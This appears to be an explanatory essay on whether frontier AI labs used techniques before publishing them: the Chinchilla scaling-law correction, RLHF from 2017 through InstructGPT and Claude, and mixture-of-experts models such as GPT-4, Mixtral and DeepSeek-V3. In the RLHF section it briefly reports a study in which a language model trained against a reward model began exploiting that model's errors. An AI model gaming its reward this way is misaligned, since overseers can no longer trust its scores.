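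This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's experiment with models of up to 901 million parameters, changing one thing at a time. They started from OpenAI's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 to allow for batch size.

| Set-up, with each change added to the last | Exponent for model size |
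|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer to each model, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's internal result into a probability for every possible token. OpenAI left it out of the count, although it accounts for roughly 90% of the parameters that matter for compute in the smallest models and only about 10% in the larger ones. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. Small models had to train on more text than was efficient to finish it, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly as compute increased. The change that Hoffmann and colleagues emphasized moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent reached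 0.50 in the last step without it.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They calculated how DeepMind's law would look if they ignored the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, and studied only models of the sizes OpenAI had used. The exponent rose from about 0.50 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out. Porian and colleagues object that this misses the warm-up problem, but both teams agree that OpenAI's way of counting parameters was a major cause of the discrepancy and the falling learning rate a minor one.

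All these flaws matter less as models grow, so the error came from extrapolating from small models to large ones. Finding it also took little compute. The whole project by Porian and colleagues used 22,300 GPU hours, about half a percent of the compute that went into Gopher, so any leading lab could have run the check in 2020.

### DeepMind's own mistake

The Chinchilla paper contained an error too. DeepMind's third method fitted an equation of the same form as the MIT group's from 2019:

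L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, and the other terms are the penalties for a limited model and for limited text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate DeepMind's fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI. They recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colors of dots in a published chart and fitted the equation again. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original fit's error bars were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

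DeepMind's fitting software had averaged errors where it should have summed them, which made it stop too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. Rounding in the published constants made the fit worse still. The repaired equation gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the main result survived:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The equation also shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, of which 0.05 comes from the model's limited size and 0.13 from the limited amount of training text. For Chinchilla it predicts 1.97, with about 0.08 from each. By the same equation, a 46-billion-parameter model trained on 0.9 trillion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model used in the fit had 16 billion parameters.

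### What the training records show

The figures below come from Hoffmann and colleagues, except those for PaLM, which Google reported in April 2022. The last column applies the later rule of 20 tokens per parameter to the compute each developer used.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
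| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 34 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 145 billion |

Every model was at least three times too large for its compute budget. The labs that built them either did not know the better rule for balancing model size and data or had some reason to ignore it.

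A shortage of text probably doesn't explain why a lab that knew the right balance would still train an oversized model on too little data. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on the same collection of text as Gopher, in slightly different proportions, and used less than one full pass of most parts of it. OpenAI also stopped training GPT-3 before it had gone through its whole collection. Cost doesn't explain the choice well either, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Prestige is harder to rule out, because a record parameter count made headlines. Megatron-Turing NLG was also partly a demonstration of its makers' training software, so it is weaker evidence of ignorance than Gopher.

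These five records are not independent judgments, however, because many developers had followed GPT-3's set-up, including its 300 billion tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues note. OpenAI also didn't follow its own equation exactly. For GPT-3's compute, the version that Porian and colleagues quote gives a model of roughly 500 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens. GPT-3 was about a third of that size and was trained on three times as much text. That was closer to the balance that the Chinchilla paper later recommended, but hardware limits or ordinary caution would explain the difference just as well as private doubts about the equation.

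PaLM is relevant because Google, which built it, had the same parent company as DeepMind. PaLM appeared at almost the same time as Chinchilla (an interviewer on the AI podcast The Inside View placed both in the same week), so Google must have trained it before the DeepMind paper was public. If PaLM's builders heard about the result, they either heard too late to use it or were not persuaded by it.

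DeepMind is documented to have used the new rule in a major training run, Chinchilla, before publishing it. It had trained Gopher around the end of 2020, apparently without knowing the rule, so it knew the rule for at most about 15 months before publication, and for at least as long as it took to train and test Chinchilla.

### Rumors about OpenAI

The best hint that OpenAI had also found the error comes from an online meetup in the second half of 2021, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI*. Sam Altman reportedly told about 250 people that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need much more compute. By the formula C = 6ND, a model of similar size can use much more compute only if it is trained on much more text. Altman also expected people to be surprised by how much AI could improve without more parameters.

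This is weak evidence. The account relies on one attendee's notes, which the attendee withdrew at Altman's request, and no recording exists. Participants later disagreed about whether Altman had said OpenAI would train GPT-4 for longer or listeners had inferred it. He credited the expected gains to better data, algorithms and fine-tuning, and mentioned a longer context (the amount of text a model can process at once), which also increases compute. OpenAI could have planned all of this without a corrected scaling law.

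GPT-4 doesn't show whether OpenAI knew how to balance model size and data before the Chinchilla paper. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, five months after the paper, and disclosed neither its size nor the amount of training text. A commenter on Robert_AIZI's *GPT-4* (2023), a blogger's summary of the release, guessed that training had begun around February 2022. Even if that is right, OpenAI could have made its main choices before the paper, after it, or partly in each period. The claim that OpenAI corrected the error privately therefore barely qualifies as "only claimed".

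It is also unclear whether Anthropic knew. Kaplan, Amodei and others who worked on the original scaling law had left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, so it had the right people to find the mistake. But it had not released a model to the public by March 2022, so there is no product from that period to examine.

### What publication changed

Labs normally use their own techniques, at least in tests, before publishing them. It is therefore correct to count the Chinchilla paper's method as "already in use inside a leading lab", but this is little indication of the paper's impact, which depended on the other labs. At least Google was still training models on fewer than two tokens per parameter when the paper came out.

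Competitors measured the result again. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2023 Google study that also found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. DeepSeek found roughly the same in 2024, though the best ratio depended on the quality of the text. Many developers have since deliberately gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterward. A small model trained on far more text than the rule recommends can be the better product. Training records from after 2022 are therefore much weaker evidence of what a lab knows, because a ratio far from 20 no longer suggests ignorance of the rule.

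Other labs would probably have found the correction eventually, because checking it took few resources and they were wasting so much compute. But nobody else had published it in 26 months, even though Baidu's 2017 results had already implied that larger language models need far more text. If OpenAI already knew, it lost a private advantage and learned little from the paper. Google, Microsoft and everyone else would have benefited just as much whether or not OpenAI knew.

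The timing may also have mattered. Under a six-month embargo like the one the *Financial Times* reported at DeepMind in 2025, the Chinchilla paper would have appeared in late September 2022, after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.

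## Was tuning on human preferences in use before its well-known papers?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published preference tuning in 2017, years before either company had a product that used it. This is nearly the opposite of the Chinchilla result, which DeepMind had before anyone outside could read it. The paper that made preference tuning famous, on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, followed in March 2022. OpenAI's customers had been using instruction-following models for about 14 months by then, but OpenAI had trained the early ones in a different way, so this is not a clear case of prior internal use.

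### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts from a pretrained model that has had some extra training on *demonstrations*, which are example answers written by people. Three steps follow:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a paid labeler picks the better one.
2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the ones people preferred get higher scores.
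3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The second step relies on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers answer A:

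P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The loss for a single comparison is

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

and the developer adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible.

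Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. It predicts a σ(1.0) = 73% chance that the labeler will choose A and a 27% chance of B. The labeler chooses B, so the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training on this comparison lowers A's score and raises B's. If the scores reach 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, the predicted chance of B is σ(0.5) = 62%, and the loss is 0.47.

In the third step, the quantity to maximize is

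R = r − β · ln(π / π₀)

In this formula, r is the reward model's score for an answer, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. B scores 0.5 higher than A, so if β is 0.1, the odds of B over A can be multiplied by up to e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, before any further shift adds more penalty than score. If β is 0.5, the limit is only about 2.7.

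The penalty is necessary because the reward model's scores become unreliable for answers unlike those it was trained on. In the Anthropic paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized a language model against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two reward models agreed well for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the language model was benefiting from the first one's errors. Later methods, such as direct preference optimization, don't use a separate reward model.

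### Three papers before InstructGPT

The 2017 paper had three authors from OpenAI and three from DeepMind. They trained simulated robots, and AI agents to play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues credited the basic approach to earlier researchers, especially Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014, and made it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

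In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on human preferences at OpenAI. With 5,000 comparisons they changed its writing style, and people preferred the result to the untuned model's text 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. On one summarization task, labelers agreed with the researchers on the best of four summaries only 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

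OpenAI fixed much of this by managing its labelers better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how researchers gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. They were choosing between two summaries rather than four, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 46%. People preferred the summaries of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples.

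OpenAI released code and some labels with the 2019 paper, and 64,832 comparisons with the 2020 one. Other groups were also publishing similar work. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Böhm and colleagues had used human ratings to train a summarizer at about the same time. By September 2020, researchers at any lab with a large language model could read how to do RLHF and download data for one task. Nobody had yet published evidence that RLHF worked for the wide range of customer requests.

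### What OpenAI was selling in 2021

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model. On January 27, 2022, it made the InstructGPT models the API's default. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says they had been "in beta on the API for more than a year", and a footnote dates an earlier version to January 2021. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* describes the 2021 trial as a pilot with select customers, so the models were not secret, but few people could try them.

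Two footnotes suggest that OpenAI did not sell RLHF models throughout 2021, although the announcement names RLHF as the core technique. A footnote in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), says that OpenAI had trained the earlier versions only on demonstrations. A footnote in the announcement says the new API models used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one in the paper. OpenAI explained the difference later in 2022 in an index of its models, and commenters on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quote the details.

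| Model on OpenAI's API | Available | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| First instruction-following version | January 2021 | Demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | By January 2022 | Demonstrations, plus model answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | The same |
| text-davinci-003 | Late November 2022 | Reinforcement learning against a reward model |

The first API model that OpenAI is documented to have trained with full RLHF therefore came out more than eight months after the paper. Text-davinci-001 fits a broad definition of preference tuning, because human judgments decided which answers it learned from, but its training did not use reinforcement learning. RLHF may still have influenced it indirectly. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, told a commenter that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, but he did not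 say how OpenAI had trained those models.

Outsiders overestimated prior use. The LessWrong post's author spent months attributing odd behavior in text-davinci-002 to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people, and nobody corrected the mistake. OpenAI is documented to have had instruction-following models in a product 14 months before the paper, and to have tested RLHF on GPT-3 by the time of the January announcement. The common belief that customers were using RLHF models in 2021 appears to be wrong.

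### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Many of the prompts came from customers who had tried early instruction-following models on OpenAI's website in 2021. Those models were not trained with RLHF, but the trial gave OpenAI data that no rival had.

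Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. InstructGPT models also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the source. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

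These results measure which answers people preferred, not how much the small model knew. OpenAI described the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had. Tuning also made the models worse at some academic tests of reading comprehension and translation, though mixing pretraining text into the process reversed much of the decline. To check whether labelers favored the models because they had helped train them, OpenAI also asked a separate group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

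OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to a mismatch between the academic tasks and what customers wanted. Classification and question answering dominate the academic collections but made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A competitor relying on public data in 2021 would have been training for the wrong tasks, and OpenAI could see that from its customers' requests.

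### Assistants at Anthropic, DeepMind and Google

Anthropic was working on the same problem before the InstructGPT paper. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues turned a 52-billion-parameter model into an assistant mainly by giving it a 4,600-word prompt of invented conversations. They had also built an interface for collecting human comparisons, and found that learning from preferences worked better than imitation on tasks where answers range from worse to better.

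Anthropic's full RLHF assistant followed in April 2022, a month after InstructGPT. Bai and colleagues had collected about 162,000 comparisons, the last 22,000 over about five weeks while updating the models roughly weekly. They must have started collecting before the InstructGPT paper came out to reach that scale. Their labeling was much less strict than OpenAI's. Crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, yet the method still worked, so OpenAI's careful management of labelers may have been less essential than its papers suggest.

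RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse at standard tests, but it improved the scores of its 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt included no examples. A university group trying the method on a small model could easily have concluded that it made models worse.

Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the 2017 and 2019 papers before leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, and Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT, so Anthropic did not discover the method independently.

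Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. On a podcast in 2026, Amodei said the company held the model back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. The April 2022 paper documents that Anthropic had a working RLHF assistant seven months before ChatGPT. The only evidence of why Anthropic kept Claude private is its own account, and no public test compares that early version with ChatGPT.

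DeepMind took part from the beginning, since Leike worked there when he co-wrote the 2017 paper. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) extended that work. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla and trained with RLHF, using comparisons between answers and judgments of whether an answer broke any of a set of rules. DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public.

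The evidence about Google is weaker. Bai and colleagues point out that its LaMDA chatbot, described in a January 2022 paper, learned from human ratings of single answers and used no reinforcement learning. Eric Chu, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes on his personal page that he initiated and led work on RLHF for code at Google in 2022–2023, but the dates don't show whether this began before ChatGPT. Prior use of RLHF at Google itself, as distinct from DeepMind, is therefore "only claimed".

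### What the InstructGPT paper and ChatGPT revealed

To build a chatbot like ChatGPT, a rival needed several things besides a large pretrained model, and these became public at different times.

| What a rival needed | When it became public |
|---|---|
| The method | June 2017, and September 2019 for language models |
| Advice on managing labelers | September 2020 |
| Evidence that customers preferred tuned models | January 2022 |
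| A full recipe for a general assistant | March 2022 |
| A large set of comparisons for an assistant | April 2022, from Anthropic |
| Evidence of mass demand | After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 |

The labs were probably open about the method early on partly because they classified it as safety research. OpenAI's alignment team wrote the InstructGPT paper, and the earlier papers also gave safety as a reason for the research. Anthropic says it generally does not publish work aimed at making models more capable, but it counts RLHF as alignment research. If a commercial team had invented the method in 2017, it might well have stayed private longer.

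The InstructGPT paper mainly contributed evidence that the method was worth using on a general-purpose model, along with practical details. For instance, OpenAI used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. Fortune (2022) had already reported the basic commercial finding in January, that both human reviewers and beta customers much preferred InstructGPT. By then, OpenAI had been able to watch customers use instruction-following models for a year, which was a real private advantage, although those models had learned from demonstrations.

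Data remained scarce for outsiders long after the method was available to them. OpenAI did not release the customer prompts or comparisons behind its InstructGPT paper. Anthropic partly filled the gap a month later by releasing its helpfulness data, but outsiders still saw a need for more. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) presented an open collection of assistant dialogues in April 2023, 13 months after the InstructGPT paper.

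OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data, so the release revealed almost nothing about technique. It did show that huge numbers of ordinary people wanted to talk to such a model. Business customers' preferences in January had not shown this, because most of those customers were developers building their own products.

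Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT launched, and initially ran it on a version of LaMDA. Anthropic was offering Claude in a closed beta, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*, and NDTV dates Claude's launch to March 2023. Neither company had enough time to build a large model and an assistant from scratch, so both must have relied mostly on work they already had. Both might have released something in 2023 anyway, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT affected their release decisions far more than their technical knowledge.

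## Who was using mixture-of-experts models before they became common?

Google researchers published the modern mixture-of-experts design in January 2017. OpenAI probably used a version of it in GPT-4, which finished training more than five years later. Preference tuning was also public years before OpenAI built a product on it, but OpenAI disclosed that use and has not confirmed this one. Rumors that GPT-4 used mixture-of-experts became public in mid-2023, and the French company Mistral released a strong open model of this kind that December. During 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a series of improvements to the method.

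### How a router chooses experts

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part combines information from different positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or *dense*, model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in a layer. A mixture-of-experts model has layers with many such networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

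The router multiplies the token's internal representation, x, by a table of learned weights, W, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1, using a standard function called softmax. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

y = Σ G(x)_i · E_i(x), where G(x) = softmax(TopK(x · W))

E_i is expert number i. Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and k is 2. The top two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The model saves compute by not running the other two.

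Without some correction, the router tends to favor the same few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it still more, and the others learn little. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used

penalty = α · N · Σ f_i · P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts and an even load, the part after α is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert gets everything, it is 4. Fedus and colleagues set α to 0.01, which balanced the load without interfering much with the main task of predicting text.

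The reduction in computation can be large. DeepSeek's flagship model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Of its 61 layers, 58 contain experts. Each of those has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 others, from which the router picks eight, so nine experts work on each token in each layer. An expert with the usual three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers has about 44 million parameters.

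| | Experts per layer | Layers | Parameters in experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in memory | 257 | 58 | 656 billion |
| Used for one token | 9 | 58 | 23 billion |

The attention parts, the three dense layers and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers add roughly 14 billion parameters to each row, which gives the published totals. By the C = 6ND rule, a dense model of the same total size would have needed about 18 times as much compute to train on the same text. But the computer still has to store all 671 billion parameters in memory, so the design suits a company serving many users at once better than a person with one graphics card.

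### Three Google papers

The idea behind mixture-of-experts models dates from 1991, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published "Adaptive mixtures of local experts". In most of the early work, the mixture was the whole model, not one layer of a larger network. Later researchers proposed running only part of a network for each input, but they mostly tested this on small image datasets and did not achieve dramatic gains. GPUs were also bad at this kind of work, because they are efficient when they process many examples together, and dividing a batch among experts leaves each one with only a few.

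Shazeer, Mirhoseini, Hinton and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, got around this at Google by pooling examples from many chips so that each expert received a full batch. They put a layer of up to thousands of experts inside a recurrent network, the kind of language model that came before the transformer, and built models with up to 137 billion parameters. One of their smaller models, with 4.3 billion, beat the best published result on a standard language benchmark after the same number of passes through the data, using 6% of the computation per word. It trained in 15 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 59 hours on 32 for the earlier record holder. That is about 13% of the GPU time, a smaller saving than in computation per word, partly because the chips ran less efficiently.

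Another Google team then added the design to the transformer. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a 600-billion-parameter model that translated 100 languages into English. Training took four days and 22 core-years on Google's own chips. The team's best dense model had only 2.3 billion parameters, translated less well and took 235.5 core-years to train. Making the mixture-of-experts model 16 times larger increased the core-years needed for training by a factor of only 3.6.

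Fedus and colleagues then simplified the router so that each token went to a single expert. The router still learned, although Shazeer and colleagues had guessed in 2017 that it would need to compare at least two experts to do so. With the same compute per token, the new models learned up to seven times faster than a dense model. The largest had about a trillion parameters and trained four times faster than Google's biggest T5 model. Google released the code and the trained models.

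By January 2021, any lab could learn from published papers how to build a very large mixture-of-experts language model and roughly how much compute it would save. In one of those papers, Fedus and colleagues blamed slow adoption on complexity, the overhead of moving data between chips, and unstable training. Google evidently still had doubts, because its 2022 model PaLM was dense.

### What people said about GPT-4

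OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose whether it was a mixture-of-experts model. In January 2023, before GPT-4's release, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in *The AI Brick Wall* that the model would break through a practical limit on dense models.

That June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, told the Latent Space podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software project who worked at Meta, replied on Twitter that he "might have heard the same". According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, Microsoft's head of Bing AI, Mikhail Parakhin, had hinted at it a day earlier. In July SemiAnalysis published a fuller account. According to The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), that account described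 a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of which were used per token. It put the training text at about 13 trillion tokens and the training cost at about $63 million.

The two sets of figures differ but give nearly the same total. Eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion, and 16 times 111 billion is 1.78 trillion. Two experts of 111 billion also come to 222 billion, almost exactly the size Hotz gave for one, so he may have passed on a garbled version of the same information. That would make the SemiAnalysis account more plausible, but the two reports would not be independent. Chintala's reply adds little confirmation, since he described something that people were passing around. He also repeated the claim that the experts had been trained on different kinds of data, whereas in Google's published designs the router and all the experts learn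 together from the same data.

Parakhin was better placed to know, because Microsoft was running GPT-4 inside Bing, but he only hinted. On its page for the interview, *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, the Latent Space podcast asks readers not to obsess over the GPT-4 discussion "as it is mostly rumor". One of the hosts, Shawn Wang, was still cautious in an interview that Schneider and Hauser published in August 2024 as *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*. He said "We don't know the size of GPT-4 even today" and described the evidence about its architecture as rumors and hints.

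OpenAI made no statement when the claims about GPT-4 appeared and does not seem to have confirmed them since. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) treats OpenAI's gpt-oss models as examples of the design, but they came out too late to show whether GPT-4 used it. GPT-4's use of mixture of experts is "credibly reported", because there is a published account and people in the industry had heard the same. The number and size of the experts are "only claimed".

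OpenAI hid its use of mixture-of-experts in GPT-4 even though the technique was already public. Patel and Wong (2023) argued in the SemiAnalysis report *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that the company kept the design closed because others could replicate it. That is a guess about motive, but a reasonable one. A rival could not learn from the published papers whether such a model would train stably at GPT-4's scale and be good enough to sell. Knowing that OpenAI had succeeded would have made a very expensive training run less risky.

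People at Meta and Microsoft seem to have heard the secret, so labs probably knew more about it than the public did. Outsiders responded quickly once it got out. By August 2023, Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, had found an open-source project that copied the rumored design by combining several fine-tuned specialist models.

### Mixtral, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeekMoE

Three developers released or announced mixture-of-experts language models between December 2023 and February 2024. Mistral was first, with Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). The model has 47 billion parameters, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because only the feed-forward parts come in sets of eight. It uses 13 billion for each token.

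Mixtral matched or beat Meta's Llama 2 70B, a dense model with five times as many active parameters, on nearly every test. It led narrowly on the MMLU exam questions (70.6% to 69.9%) and by much more on competition mathematics (28.4% to 13.8%). Jiang and colleagues also checked which experts handled which text. They expected experts to specialize in subjects such as biology or philosophy but found no clear pattern by topic. The router seemed to respond more to syntax, often sending the indentation in computer code to the same expert.

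Mistral did not need inside information about GPT-4 to build Mixtral, because GShard's similar design had been public since 2020. Jiang and colleagues compare Mixtral to GShard, but Mixtral has a simpler router and puts experts in every layer instead of every other one. The rumors about GPT-4 might still have encouraged Mistral to try the approach.

Google (2024) told developers on February 15, 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used "a new Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) approach". In the main announcement, *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis listed Google's earlier papers and called the company a pioneer of the technique. They said the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as the largest Gemini 1.0 model with less compute. If "new" means that earlier Gemini models were dense, OpenAI had used Google's invention in a flagship model about a year and a half before Google announced one of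 its own. But Google might only have meant a new version of the design.

Google shared only some details of its mixture-of-experts models. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) cites eight earlier works on the technique, including the Mixtral paper, but does not give the number or size of the experts.

DeepSeek published more detail, along with a new idea. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, argued that when a model has only eight or 16 experts, each must handle unrelated kinds of knowledge. They split each expert into smaller ones and used proportionally more of them for each token, which leaves the computation unchanged. Choosing two experts from 16 allows 120 combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router chooses eight from 64, which allows about 4.4 billion. They also set aside a few shared experts for every token to use, so that the others would not all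 have to learn common knowledge. Dai and colleagues credit Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022) with an earlier version of shared experts.

DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model performed about as well as Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with roughly 40% of the computation. DeepSeek released the weights in January 2024, only weeks after Mistral released Mixtral, so it is very unlikely to have started the project in response.

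### What DeepSeek-V3 added

DeepSeek-V3 used far more fine-grained experts, 256 per layer, and balanced the load among them differently. A penalty for uneven load conflicts with the main goal of predicting text, so DeepSeek replaced most of it with a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the system lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the router chooses, but not how much weight their outputs get. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, this method raised scores on a coding test from 40.2% to 46.3% and on grade-school mathematics from 70.7% to 74.5%, though the MMLU score fell by about a point.

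DeepSeek's other major improvement was to attention. When a model generates text, it stores a *key* and a *value* for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The key helps determine how relevant the token is, and the value carries the information it contributes. This key-value cache can take up a lot of memory in long conversations. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. With standard attention, each head would need a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

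*Multi-head latent attention* instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values for all 128 heads. It stores another 64 numbers for the token's position, 576 in total. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, the cache shrinks from about 512 gigabytes to 9.

That comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because other developers had already found ways to shrink the cache. In Mixtral, groups of four heads share one key and one value. If DeepSeek-V3 had used eight shared sets, as Mixtral does, it would have stored 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. Its actual cache is only about 3.6 times smaller than that. But *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that sharing makes models perform somewhat worse than standard attention, while latent attention did better than the standard version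 in DeepSeek's tests.

### Had American labs already found these improvements?

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei called DeepSeek's V3 model "the real innovation", more so than R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek had just released to far more attention. He singled out V3's handling of the key-value cache and said it pushed mixture of experts further than before. But he expected US and Chinese labs to adopt the improvements soon "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them".

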